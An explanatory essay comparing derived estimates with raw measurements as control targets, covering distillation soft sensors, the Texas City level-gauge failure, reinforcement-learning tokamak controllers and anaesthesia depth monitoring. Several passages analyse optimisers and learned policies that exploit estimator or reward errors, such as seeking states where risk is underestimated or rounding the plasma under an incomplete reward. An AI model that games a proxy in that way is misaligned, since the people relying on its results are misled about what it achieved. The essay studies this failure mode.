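Benzene boils at 80.1°C at normal atmospheric pressure, and toluene at 110.6°C. A standard formula, the Antoine equation, gives each liquid's vapour pressure *P* (in millimetres of mercury) at a temperature *T* (in °C):

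> log₁₀ *P* = *A* − *B* ÷ (*T* + *C*)

For benzene the usual constants are *A* = 6.90565, *B* = 1211.033 and *C* = 220.79, and for toluene they are 6.95464, 1344.8 and 219.482. If *x* is the fraction of benzene in the liquid, the mixture boils when

> *x* × *P*benzene + (1 − *x*) × *P*toluene = pressure on the tray

Suppose the engineer wants the liquid on one tray to be 90 per cent benzene. At normal pressure, 760 millimetres of mercury, that mixture boils at 82.2°C, so the engineer sets the controller to hold 82.2°C.

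Then the pressure rises by 5 per cent to 798 millimetres, perhaps because the condenser is cooling less well. The liquid is still 90 per cent benzene, but it now boils at 83.8°C. At normal pressure this temperature would mean 83 per cent benzene, so the controller responds as if there were too much toluene. It cuts the heating or adds reflux until the tray is back at 82.2°C, when the liquid is 98 per cent benzene. If it adds reflux, the plant spends money on unneeded purity. A 5 per cent fall in pressure is worse, because holding the tray at 82.2°C would then leave the liquid only 82 per cent benzene, although the display would show the target temperature.

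Rearranging the boiling equation gives an estimate that takes the pressure into account:

> *x* = (pressure − *P*toluene) ÷ (*P*benzene − *P*toluene)

At 83.8°C the two vapour pressures are about 331 and 850 millimetres, so the estimate is (798 − 331) ÷ (850 − 331) = 0.90, and the controller correctly does nothing.

| Situation | Tray temperature | Pressure gauge | Benzene estimated from temperature alone | Benzene estimated from both | True benzene |
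|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.2°C | 760 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pressure up 5% | 83.8°C | 798 | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| After the temperature controller reacts | 82.2°C | 798 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Pressure normal, gauge reads 5% high | 82.2°C | 798 | 90% | 98% | 90% |

In the last row, the correction relies on a faulty gauge and introduces an error of 8 percentage points, whereas the plain temperature controller would have been right. Which design is better depends on whether the pressure or the gauge is more likely to drift.

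The location of the thermometer matters too. Near the top of the column, where the liquid is almost pure, raising the benzene content from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent lowers the boiling point by only 0.08°C. A 0.25 per cent change in pressure has the same effect. Engineers therefore often place the thermometer several trays from the end, where temperature responds more to composition. *Control and Estimation Co-Design via Envelope-Theorem Gradients* (2026) optimises sensor positions, estimator and controller together for a twelve-stage column. The method moved three temperature sensors away from the bottom and spread them over the middle and upper trays.

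### When an optimiser leaves the range of the data

Many soft sensors are fits to plant records rather than formulas from physics. Suppose the column's pressure has always stayed within 2 per cent of normal, and an engineer fits a straight-line formula to those records:

> estimated benzene (%) = 90 − 4.68 × (*T* − 82.17) + 0.202 × (pressure − 760)

For liquid close to 90 per cent benzene, this is accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point over the recorded range, so it would pass any test on routine data.

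The owner now installs an optimiser that minimises energy use, which is easy to meter, while keeping the estimate at 90 per cent. Lowering the pressure is a legitimate way to save energy. Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, notes that when column pressure is free to vary, the lowest pressure is often best because the components usually become easier to separate. But the estimate comes from a linear formula fitted to a curved relation between temperature, pressure and composition.

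| Pressure (mm of mercury) | Change from normal | Temperature at which the estimate is 90% | True benzene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | none | 82.2°C | 90% |
| 684 | −10% | 78.9°C | 89% |
| 608 | −20% | 75.6°C | 87% |
| 380 | −50% | 65.8°C | 68% |

This is estimator failure under control, and the error grows faster than the change in pressure. The error also makes low pressures appear to save more energy than they do, because a less pure product takes less energy to make. The optimiser is therefore rewarded for both the real saving and the error.

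Holding the raw temperature at 82.2°C when the pressure is 608 millimetres of mercury would leave the tray at 59 per cent benzene, a far worse result than using the fitted estimate. The vapour-pressure formula would give the right answer in every row.

### Laboratory samples, physical models and limits

The most common remedy is to take a sample to the laboratory, perhaps once a shift, and shift the estimate towards the result:

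> new correction = old correction + *k* × (laboratory result − corrected estimate when the sample was taken)

The factor *k* is between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of one bad laboratory result on the controller. At 608 millimetres the laboratory would find about 87.2 per cent benzene, and with *k* = 1 the engineer would subtract 2.8 points from later estimates. That would correct the estimate at 608 millimetres, but if the optimiser then went down to 380 before the next sample, the tray would still be only 70 per cent benzene. Laboratory correction works well against slow drift, but an optimiser can change a column's operating conditions a lot between samples.

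Physical models extrapolate better because the same equations apply inside and outside the recorded range, but they have their own assumptions. The benzene formula assumes that the tray holds only benzene and toluene, so if the feed brings in a third liquid with a lower boiling point, the formula will count it as extra benzene. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) combines a neural network with physical equations and reconstructs conditions tray by tray while the column is changing. That is good evidence for using the model to monitor a column, but letting a controller optimise the model's estimates would be a harder test.

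The engineer can also restrict the optimiser to conditions like those in the records. If the pressure must stay within 5 per cent of normal, the straight-line formula's error in this example is under 0.2 points. The plant loses any savings available at lower pressures unless the engineers run the column there, take samples and refit the formula. BCOOLER, the cooling controller, used a softer version of this limit by staying further from a constraint wherever its neural networks' predictions differed.

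### The level reading at Texas City

A number on a control-room screen can depend on an assumption the operators don't know about. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a distillation tower after maintenance had overfilled it with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through relief valves and a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how the level display misled the operators.

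The display showed the liquid level as a percentage of a five-foot span near the tower's base. The instrument derived that level from the buoyant force on a submerged weight. The force depends on how much of the weight the liquid covers and on the liquid's density, so converting it to a level requires an assumed density. Investigators found the instrument set for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. The data sheet that technicians should have used to calibrate it dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. On the day of the accident, the liquid at the base reached about 300°F (149°C), where its density was about 0.55 times that of water.

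Once the liquid covered the weight completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density. From their tests, the investigators concluded that the fully submerged instrument would read 100 per cent at a relative density of 0.705. If the reading is proportional to density, it should have been 0.55 ÷ 0.705 = 78 per cent at that day's density of 0.55, which matches what the screen showed. As the furnace heated the liquid, the displayed level fell from 97 per cent to 78 per cent over about three hours. The real level rose to 158 feet (48 metres) in a tower 170 feet tall, and ten minutes later the tower overflowed.

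In this case people controlled the tower, and by heating it they made the density assumption less accurate. The heating also made the false reading believable, because the operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up.

The correct density would not necessarily have prevented the accident. This kind of instrument cannot read above 100 per cent, so it would have shown that the span was full but not that another 149 feet of liquid stood above it. Operators had filled the tower beyond the instrument's range in 15 of the previous 19 startups, and might have kept filling it anyway. A separate high-level alarm also failed, and the sight glass was too dirty to read. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes the disaster to organisational and safety failings at every level of BP, including cost-cutting and poor maintenance.

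A different derived quantity, inflow minus outflow, could have exposed the error. About 20,000 barrels a day were flowing into the tower. The outflow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day when little or nothing was leaving, but even with that faulty reading, the difference would have shown nearly 16,000 barrels a day building up, or about 2,000 barrels in three hours. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

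### Choosing what to hold constant

Sigurd Skogestad, a process-control researcher in Norway, offers a way to choose between raw and derived variables before building the controller. Let *J* be the cost of running the plant, *d* the disturbances that the operator cannot control, and *c* the variable that the controller holds constant. The loss is the extra cost compared with perfect operation:

> *L* = *J*(*c*, *d*) − *J*opt(*d*)

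where *J*opt is the lowest possible cost under those disturbances. The engineer calculates this loss for each candidate variable over a list of likely disturbances and measurement errors. If some variable keeps the loss acceptably small with a constant setpoint, Skogestad calls the result "self-optimizing control". A cook who follows a recipe's oven temperature and baking time is doing something similar, since holding those two numbers usually gives a well-baked cake.

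Loss has two sources. The setpoint may become wrong when conditions change the best value of *c*, or the controller may miss the setpoint because of measurement error or poor control. A small example from the paper shows how these two sources trade off. The controller chooses *u*, the loss is (*u* − *d*)², and the disturbance *d* and measurement error *e* can each range from −1 to 1.

| Variable held at zero | Loss | Worst case |
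|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × (*u* − *d*) | (10*e*)² | 100 |
| 20*u* | (0.05*e* − *d*)² | 1.10 |
| 10*u* − 5*d* | (0.1*e* − 0.5*d*)² | 0.36 |

The first variable is perfectly valid, since it is zero exactly when the cost is lowest, whatever the disturbance. But it is by far the worst choice, because it responds so weakly to *u* that a measurement error of 1 makes *u* wrong by 10. The second variable responds strongly to *u* but does not account for the disturbance. The third corrects for half of the disturbance and performs best.

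Skogestad then applies the method to a simulated reactor in which chemical A turns into B, the product, and B gradually turns into C, which is waste. The liquid has to stay long enough for B to form but leave before too much of it turns into C. The average losses below are in percentage points of B, for feeds containing two different impurities. A loss under 0.5 counts as acceptable.

| Variable held constant | Some C in the feed | Some B in the feed |
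|---|---|---|
| Liquid in the tank ÷ feed rate | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Liquid in the tank | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Concentration of A | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Concentration of B | impossible in some conditions | impossible in some conditions |

Holding the concentration of B constant fails, even though the reactor is meant to produce B, because the highest concentration it can reach changes with the conditions and is sometimes below the fixed target. The ranking of the other options nearly reverses when the impurity changes, so neither the raw reading nor the ratio is better in general.

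The paper's distillation example separates propylene from propane and sets a limit of $0.04 a minute on the loss from each disturbance. The top product's purity has to be held, which leaves one more controlled variable to choose. Holding the reflux flow constant loses $0.51 a minute when the feed rate rises by 30 per cent. Holding the ratio of reflux to feed loses nothing, because the best ratio doesn't depend on the feed rate. Controlling the bottom composition also keeps the loss within the limit, and a 20 per cent error in it costs $0.01 a minute, compared with $0.12 for the ratio. Skogestad still recommends the ratio because online composition measurements are often unreliable and expensive, and controlling the composition at both ends of a column is difficult.

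The method depends on how complete and accurate its list of disturbances and errors is. It also treats measurement error as independent of the controller's actions, but an optimiser may move the plant towards conditions where the error is large and makes the result look better than it is. Holding a variable at a setpoint limits this risk, because moving the measured value past the setpoint doesn't improve the controller's objective.

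### Soft sensors in learned controllers

Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, used a reinforcement learning program to design the variable that a controller holds constant. They simulated a reactor in which concentration is hard to measure in real time. The program received only two temperatures, from the reactor and its cooling jacket, and learned a formula for the best valve opening. A conventional controller then kept the difference between the actual opening and the formula's output at zero.

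The reward penalised valve opening and any departure of the concentration from its target. The simulator could supply the true concentration during training. While the feed temperature varied at random, the learned formula averaged a reward of −0.84 per step, where closer to zero is better. A formula fitted to steady conditions averaged −0.90, and holding the jacket at a constant 65.7°C averaged −3.23. Both derived variables did much better than the raw temperature. The comparison puts the raw temperature at some disadvantage, because the 65.7°C setpoint was the best value for one feed temperature and nobody updated it.

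Zhuo and colleagues also propose to keep training the formula after installation, and they tested this on a second simulated reactor with a slightly smaller volume. Each update requires a reward calculated from the concentration, which in a real plant would have to come from a slow analyser or another soft sensor. With a soft sensor, the program would be learning to improve the estimated concentration, and could also learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

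When there is no physical model and only historical data, one option is offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller on past records without letting it experiment. *HOFLON* (2025) applies it to starting up plants and switching between products, and identifies the main difficulty as judging combinations of conditions and actions that the records don't contain. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains why this gets worse during training. The learner estimates the future results of each action and picks the action with the best estimate, so it increasingly picks actions whose results it has overestimated.

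Conservative Q-learning, one of the methods in the survey, counters this by lowering the learner's value estimates for actions that are rare in the data. A learner trained this way on the benzene column's records would be unlikely to lower the pressure far below normal. It would avoid the tray with 68 per cent benzene, but it would also miss any real energy savings at pressures the operators had never tried.

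## Fusion plasmas: computed shape or magnetic signals

Physicists cannot check an estimate of the plasma's shape in a tokamak as directly as a refinery can check an estimate of composition by sending a sample to the laboratory. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel surrounded by magnetic coils, which researchers use to study nuclear fusion, the process that powers stars. The gas inside is so hot that electrons separate from atomic nuclei, making it a plasma. Because a plasma conducts electricity, the coils can push on it and hold it away from the walls. Tall, narrow plasmas keep their heat better than round ones, but they drift up or down within milliseconds unless the coils keep correcting their position.

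No instrument reads the position of the plasma's edge during an experiment. Wire loops and small probes around the vessel measure the magnetic field, which comes partly from the coils and partly from a large electric current in the plasma. A computer then works backwards from these readings to the distribution of current. It considers only distributions in which the forces balance:

> *J* × *B* = ∇*p*

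*J* is the current density, *B* is the magnetic field and ∇*p* is the pressure gradient, so the magnetic force balances the plasma's outward pressure. The computer picks the distribution that best fits the readings and takes the plasma's edge to be the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself. Physicists call this procedure equilibrium reconstruction. Conventional controllers run it continuously and correct the difference between the estimated and desired shapes.

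### Training on a simulated plasma

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced this chain of calculations with a single neural network. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, worked on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne.

The network was trained in a simulator that solves the force-balance equation as the coil voltages change, so the complete state of the simulated plasma, including its exact edge, is known at every step. The reward compares that state with the experimenters' targets, such as 32 points on the desired edge, the total current and the position. Each error becomes a score between 0 and 1, and a weighted formula combines the scores so that the worst one counts most. Breaking an operating limit ends the run and brings a large penalty.

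Training involves two networks. The critic estimates how much future reward an action will bring. It can be large and slow because it runs only during training. The policy sets 19 coil voltages 10,000 times a second, and has to finish each calculation within 50 microseconds on the tokamak's own computer. It receives the targets and 92 measurements: 34 from flux loops, 38 from magnetic probes, 19 coil currents and the difference between two of those currents. With 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, training usually took one to three days.

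The researchers then ran the policy on TCV without further adjustment. A conventional controller formed the plasma, then handed control to the policy. In the first test the policy raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm vertically and returned it to its starting condition. The root-mean-square error was 0.75 cm for the shape and 0.62 kiloamperes for the current, compared with goals of 2 cm and 5 kiloamperes. In another experiment, a policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

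The 0.75 cm is the distance between the target edge and the edge that equilibrium reconstruction computed afterwards. The reconstruction uses the same force-balance equation as the simulator and the same kind of sensors as the policy, so it could miss an error it shares with either of them. Cameras provide a more independent check, and the reconstruction typically agrees with them to about 1 cm. Even if the 0.75 cm and the 1 cm added up, the total would usually be within the 2 cm goal.

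### A derived reward with nearly raw inputs

The controller on TCV has a derived objective, but its inputs are raw measurements with only some filtering. This is possible because the reward is needed only during training, when the simulator can supply it.

The simulator calculates the reward from the actual simulated edge of the plasma, so the policy has no incentive to tamper with measurements. If it distorted the field near one probe so that the plasma appeared to be in the right place, its reward would not increase. BCOOLER lacked this protection because its temperature limit applied to a sensor reading.

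But the simulator's state is only as accurate as its physics. If a simulated plasma stays stable where a real one would not, the policy can earn full reward in simulation and then lose control of the real plasma. This is estimator failure under control, with the simulator as the estimator.

At the start of each simulated run, Degrave and colleagues drew new values for the plasma's resistance, its pressure and how strongly its current concentrates in the centre, using ranges from past experiments. The policy never saw these values, so it had to work across the whole range. The researchers also added realistic noise and delays to the simulated sensors and power supplies.

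The researchers used penalties and early stopping to keep the policy away from regions where they knew the simulator was poor, a method they call "learned-region avoidance". For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when the current in a coil changes direction. The researchers discouraged currents near zero, and the policy learned to use higher voltages to get through zero. This method only helps with faults the designers already know about.

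An accurate simulator would not fix an incomplete reward either. When the researchers rewarded only the position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. That was a sensible solution to the task as specified, but it would have ruined an experiment that needed a tall plasma.

### A sharper reward

In a follow-up on TCV, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, changed how the reward depends on the error. The score for an error *e* is

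> score = 2 ÷ (1 + 19^((*e* − *good*) ÷ (*bad* − *good*))), with a maximum of 1

An error scores 1 if it equals *good* and 0.1 if it equals *bad*. For shape, *good* was originally 0.5 cm and *bad* was 5 cm, so a policy gained nothing by reducing an error below 0.5 cm. The new settings were 0 and 2.5 cm.

| Shape error | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
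| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.01 |

On a simple task, holding a plasma steady, the sharper reward cut the average simulated error over five training runs from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. On a harder task, using a similarly sharpened reward from the start of training usually failed, because a policy far from the target got almost no signal about how to improve. Training first with the original reward and then with the sharper one worked better.

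The tests on the real machine were less encouraging. Tracey and colleagues compared two policies on the simple task. The one trained with the sharper reward had a lower error in simulation (0.178 cm, against 0.350 cm) but a higher error on TCV (0.863 cm, against 0.698 cm). The researchers suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned policy handled this less well. With only one discharge for each policy, the difference could also be chance.

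The sharper reward did help in a "snowflake" experiment, which brings two X-points close together. An X-point is a place where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself. The error in locating these points on TCV fell by 52 per cent, from 3.66 to 1.74 cm, though the simulation had predicted 92 per cent. The new policy also lost control of the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over, and the error figures cover only the time before that.

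### Conditions the policy had not met

Later work on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, shows how a policy with raw inputs can still depend on a hidden estimate. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) also rewarded the policy based on the simulated shape and gave it only magnetic signals and coil currents as inputs. Their first controllers had trained mostly on plasmas that were cooling. In real plasmas with strong heating, the shape error grew as the pressure rose, and in one discharge the outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

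The policy has to infer the plasma's shape to control it, and the correct inference depends on the plasma's pressure. Subbotin and colleagues retrained with a wide range of pressures, holding the pressure constant during each simulated run. The new controllers performed equally well at every pressure tested. One usually kept the average edge error below 1.2 cm, although the vertical error at the X-point was still about 4 cm.

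Sensors can also fail. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) switched off each of DIII-D's 114 magnetic sensors with a probability of 30 per cent at the start of every simulated run. The policy learned to work with the remaining sensors and carried out two shape changes on the real machine. The researchers also trained the network to estimate the shape error, and checked this estimate against conventional reconstruction on experimental data. The estimate gives engineers a derived quantity to monitor, even though the controller works directly from sensor signals.

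In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) addressed the narrower problem of keeping the plasma at the right height in EXL-50U, a compact tokamak in China. The reward at each step is the reduction in the plasma's distance from its target height. The learned controller ran in more than ten discharges. In the seven they analysed in detail, it typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and it was about as accurate as the conventional controller while requiring less effort from the coils.

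Xing and colleagues found that the policy had about twice the conventional controller's time-weighted error in simulations of a discharge it had not trained on. They then added an integral term, which accumulates past errors and keeps correcting until the measured height matches the target. This cut the error to less than half the conventional controller's. An integral term can correct for errors in the simulator, but if the height measurement is wrong, it will move the plasma to the wrong height.

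In a simulation of a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, a biased measurement led a control policy to hold the plasma at the wrong energy. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained the policy to control two derived quantities, including the plasma's thermal energy, which had a target of 270 megajoules. Partway through a test, they added 50 megajoules to the policy's energy reading. The policy cut the heating until the reading was back at 273, which left the true energy at about 223. With a bias of −50, the true energy ended at about 318.

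This is good evidence, as Choi and colleagues say, that the policy responds to measurements instead of repeating memorised settings. But the plasma's actual energy was off by nearly the full measurement error. The reward was computed from the true simulated energy, but the energy reading was always correct during training, so the policy had no reason to learn to correct for errors in it. Computing the reward in a simulator keeps sensor errors out of the reward, but the policy still needs training with biased readings, or a second measurement to compare them with.

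### Plasma pressure and a predicted risk

Some goals depend on quantities that detailed physical simulations can't calculate quickly enough for real-time control. One is the risk of a "tearing" instability, which breaks and reconnects the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma. Tearing often leads to a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. Magnetic coils can detect tearing once it begins, but by then it may be too late to save the plasma.

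Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, therefore used a neural network that had learned from past DIII-D experiments. It predicts the plasma's normalised pressure β and a tearing score *T* between 0 and 1, both 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward combines them:

> reward = β if *T* < *k*; otherwise *k* − *T*

The threshold *k* sets how much risk is acceptable. With *k* = 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, a predicted risk of 0.49 gives a reward of 2.3, while a risk of 0.60 gives −0.1. The controller adjusts the heating power and one aspect of the plasma's shape. Its inputs are also derived. It receives reconstructed profiles of temperature, density, rotation, pressure and the magnetic field's twist, whereas the TCV controller received raw signals.

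In one discharge, a conventional controller held the pressure at 2.3 until tearing began at 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. Another discharge was stable at a pressure of 1.7. The learned controller with *k* = 0.5 kept the plasma going until the planned end and achieved more pressure over time than the stable discharge. The learned controller with *k* = 0.7 also kept the plasma going until the planned end, though at a higher predicted risk.

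The most cautious controller, with *k* = 0.2, lost its plasma. The network correctly predicted the instability about 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the heating. But the heating was already at a minimum that operators had set for another reason. The training had left out this minimum, so the controller had learned to rely on an action that was unavailable on the real machine.

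Seo and colleagues report that the estimated risk stayed just below the threshold with *k* = 0.5. This is weak evidence of safety, because the estimate comes from the same network as the reward. The lack of a disruption is better evidence. Before the learned controller took over, all but one of the session's discharges had disrupted. Afterwards, two disrupted, the one with *k* = 0.2 and one in which an unrelated fault reduced the plasma current. This was a single session with few discharges.

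### If the risk prediction is wrong

Errors in the risk prediction do not cancel out once a controller optimises it. The example below uses invented values for two plasma states, with *k* = 0.5.

| State | Pressure | True risk | Predicted risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, accurate prediction | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Safe, risk overestimated | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.1 |
| Dangerous, accurate prediction | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.3 |
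| Dangerous, risk underestimated | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.4 |

If the network overestimates the risk of a safe state, the controller avoids that state and loses some pressure. But a dangerous state gets the highest reward when the network underestimates its risk, so a controller that searches for high pressure below the threshold will tend to find these errors. More training would not correct this, because the network supplies both the simulated response and the reward.

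Seo and colleagues reduced this danger by starting every training step from a recorded plasma and predicting only 25 milliseconds ahead, so errors could not build up over a long simulation. They also checked that the conditions in the controlled discharges were within the range of the network's training data. But the reward has no term for the network's uncertainty. A safety margin on *T* like BCOOLER's would make the tearing controller more conservative in unfamiliar conditions.

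A similar failure has happened on a real machine. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, in which researchers trained a policy on a learned model that could not predict fast instabilities. The policy drove the plasma into an unstable state and triggered a large tearing instability.

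Wu and colleagues' own method adds a reward for behaving like the conventional controller in 1,115 past discharges on HL-3, a Chinese tokamak. A second network is trained to distinguish the policy's actions from the recorded ones, and the policy's reward is higher when that network fails. The records exclude failed discharges and those that ended in major disruptions, so imitation should keep the policy near conditions that have worked before. Like conservative Q-learning, this method gives up some possible gains for safety. Wu and colleagues have tested it only in a simulator.

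## Anaesthesia: a brain-activity index or a gas concentration

Anaesthetists also choose between derived and raw numbers, and they have much better evidence than tokamak researchers, because several trials randomly assigned patients to one kind of target or the other. They aim to keep the patient unconscious during surgery, with no memory of it afterwards, using no more anaesthetic than necessary. Too much can cause unstable blood pressure during the operation and confusion afterwards, while too little can cause awareness, in which the patient is conscious during surgery and remembers it later. Awareness can do lasting psychological harm, and it happens to one or two surgical patients in a thousand, and to as many as ten in a thousand among those at high risk.

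### An index of brain signals and a reading from the breath

The bispectral index (BIS) runs from 0, for no detectable electrical activity in the brain, to 100, for full wakefulness. The usual target during surgery is 40 to 60. A monitor uses a proprietary formula to calculate the index from the electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint electrical signals picked up by electrodes on the forehead. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, describe the formula as a weighted sum of features of the signal, including how much energy it has at different frequencies and whether waves at different frequencies keep in step. The developers fitted the formula to a database of behavioural assessments of sedated people. BIS is therefore an estimate of an unobserved quantity, and it is based on behaviour, even though a person can stop responding while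 still conscious.

The alternative is the end-tidal anaesthetic concentration, the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the last part of each exhaled breath. That air comes from deep in the lungs, where the gas is close to equilibrium with the blood. Anaesthetists express the reading as a multiple of the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the level at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. For sevoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, 1 MAC is about 2 per cent in a middle-aged adult, so a lower limit of 0.7 MAC means about 1.4 per cent. Dividing by a constant makes this number slightly derived, but it involves no model of the individual patient's brain.

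The gas concentration reflects how much drug is in the lungs. This isn't a measure of unconsciousness either, because patients differ in how strongly their brains respond to the same amount. In principle BIS can capture that difference, which is the main argument for it. But BIS can take up to a minute to respond when a patient starts to rouse, according to WashU's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness*. Its accuracy also depends on the drug. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an anaesthetist's review of the research, points out that nitrous oxide has a significant anaesthetic effect but hardly changes the EEG.

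### What happened in the trials

*Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia* (2004) reports an early trial, B-Aware, that favoured the index. Researchers assigned 2,463 high-risk patients to BIS-guided anaesthesia or routine care. Two patients in the BIS group had confirmed awareness, compared with 11 in the routine-care group, a reduction of 82 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 98 per cent). At $16 per use, preventing one case would cost about $2,200.

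B-Aware's routine-care group had no protocol for any other numeric target, so the trial could not separate the benefit of BIS from the benefit of having a target. The B-Unaware trial, reported in *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* (2008), randomly assigned 2,000 high-risk patients to a target BIS of 40 to 60 or a target gas concentration of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC. Each group had two definite cases of awareness. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.56 to 0.57 percentage points, so either target could have been better by more than five cases per thousand, although the observed rate was two per thousand.

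The two targets also led to nearly identical treatment. The average gas concentration was 0.81 MAC in the BIS group and 0.82 in the gas group, so using BIS did not reduce gas use. In three of the four cases of awareness, the concentration had been below 0.7 MAC, while BIS had been above 60 in only one. But low gas readings were common, so this is weak evidence that the gas reading gives better warning. If patients' average concentrations followed a bell curve with the reported spread, about three in ten were below 0.7 MAC, and nearly all of those had no awareness.

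Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2011), in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population*, repeated the comparison in the larger BAG-RECALL trial, with 6,041 patients and audible alarms for both numbers. There were seven definite cases of awareness in the BIS group and two in the gas group, a difference of 0.17 percentage points in favour of gas (interval −0.03 to 0.38). If each of the nine cases had been equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18 per cent of the time. With possible cases included, the counts were 19 and 8, and the interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.74 points, excludes zero. Avidan and colleagues had designed the trial to test whether BIS was better, so they concluded only that they had not shown this.

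Both of these trials enrolled high-risk patients. *Prevention of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall in an unselected surgical population* (Mashour, Shanks and colleagues, 2012) compared alarms based on BIS with alarms based on gas concentration in ordinary surgical patients. The trial stopped early because it was unlikely to find a difference. This time the BIS group had slightly fewer cases of awareness.

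| Trial | Compared with BIS | Definite awareness, BIS | Definite awareness, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | Routine care | 2 of 1,225 | 11 of 1,238 |
| B-Unaware | Gas target | 2 of 967 | 2 of 974 |
| BAG-RECALL | Gas target | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 |
| Mashour and colleagues | Gas target | 8 of 9,460 | 11 of 9,376 |

The three comparisons with gas total 17 cases among 13,288 patients with a BIS target and 15 among 13,202 with a gas target, or about 1.3 and 1.1 per thousand. This sum ignores differences between the trials, but it makes a large advantage for either target unlikely, though a moderate one could still exist. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from two cases per thousand to one.

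The results of B-Aware and the later trials can be consistent if either target is better than none. Mashour and colleagues found some support for this, as definite or possible awareness was 4.7 times as common in patients who had received neither kind of alarm as in the BIS group. But they added this analysis afterwards, and the patients without alarms were not a randomised group. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* also objects that B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL had no standard-care group, so they cannot show how much the gas alarm helped. Still, when the anaesthetic is a gas, these trials give little reason to pay for the derived index as well as the gas reading.

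### When there is no gas to measure

In total intravenous anaesthesia, the patient receives a drug such as propofol through a vein and breathes no anaesthetic gas, so there is no exhaled concentration to read. Commercial pumps can aim for a chosen level of propofol in the blood, but they calculate that level from the dose and a model of how an average person of the patient's age, weight, height and sex distributes the drug. The alternative to BIS is therefore also a derived quantity, and it uses no measurement of the drug's effect on the patient.

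Moore and colleagues gave propofol to 15 healthy volunteers and compared the BIS that a standard model predicted with the BIS on the monitor. At the deeper of two target levels, most volunteers' readings were well above or well below the prediction. The volunteers were young and much like the people whose data had been used to build the model, so it would probably fit older and sicker patients less well.

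A large trial in China supports using the index here. *Bispectral index monitoring prevent awareness during total intravenous anesthesia* (2011) reports on 5,228 patients. Anaesthetists could see the BIS monitor in one group, with a recommended range of 40 to 60, and a cover hid the screen in the other. Awareness occurred in 4 of 2,919 patients (0.14 per cent) with a visible monitor and 15 of 2,309 (0.65 per cent) without one. The group sizes differ by far more than one-to-one randomisation would produce by chance, which is a reason for some caution.

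The researchers recovered BIS recordings for six of the 19 patients who had been aware. In five, the index had stayed above 60 for 19 to 106 minutes, so a visible reading could have warned the anaesthetist. In the sixth, the index was stable and below 60 throughout.

### Awake, paralysed and apparently anaesthetised

Many surgical patients also receive a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the muscles and makes it easier to insert a breathing tube and to operate, but does not cause unconsciousness. A paralysed patient who wakes up cannot move or call out, so a monitor of consciousness would be most useful for these patients.

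*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* recounts a 2015 experiment in which Peter Schuller and colleagues gave ten volunteers muscle relaxants but no anaesthetic. The volunteers stayed awake, and a tight cuff kept the drug out of one forearm so that they could communicate. Schuller's team ran two versions of the BIS monitor, and the median index fell to 66 with suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium. In some volunteers the index was below 60 for several minutes, and the lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, well inside the target range for surgery. Apart from the loss of signals from muscles and eye movements, the EEG did not change.

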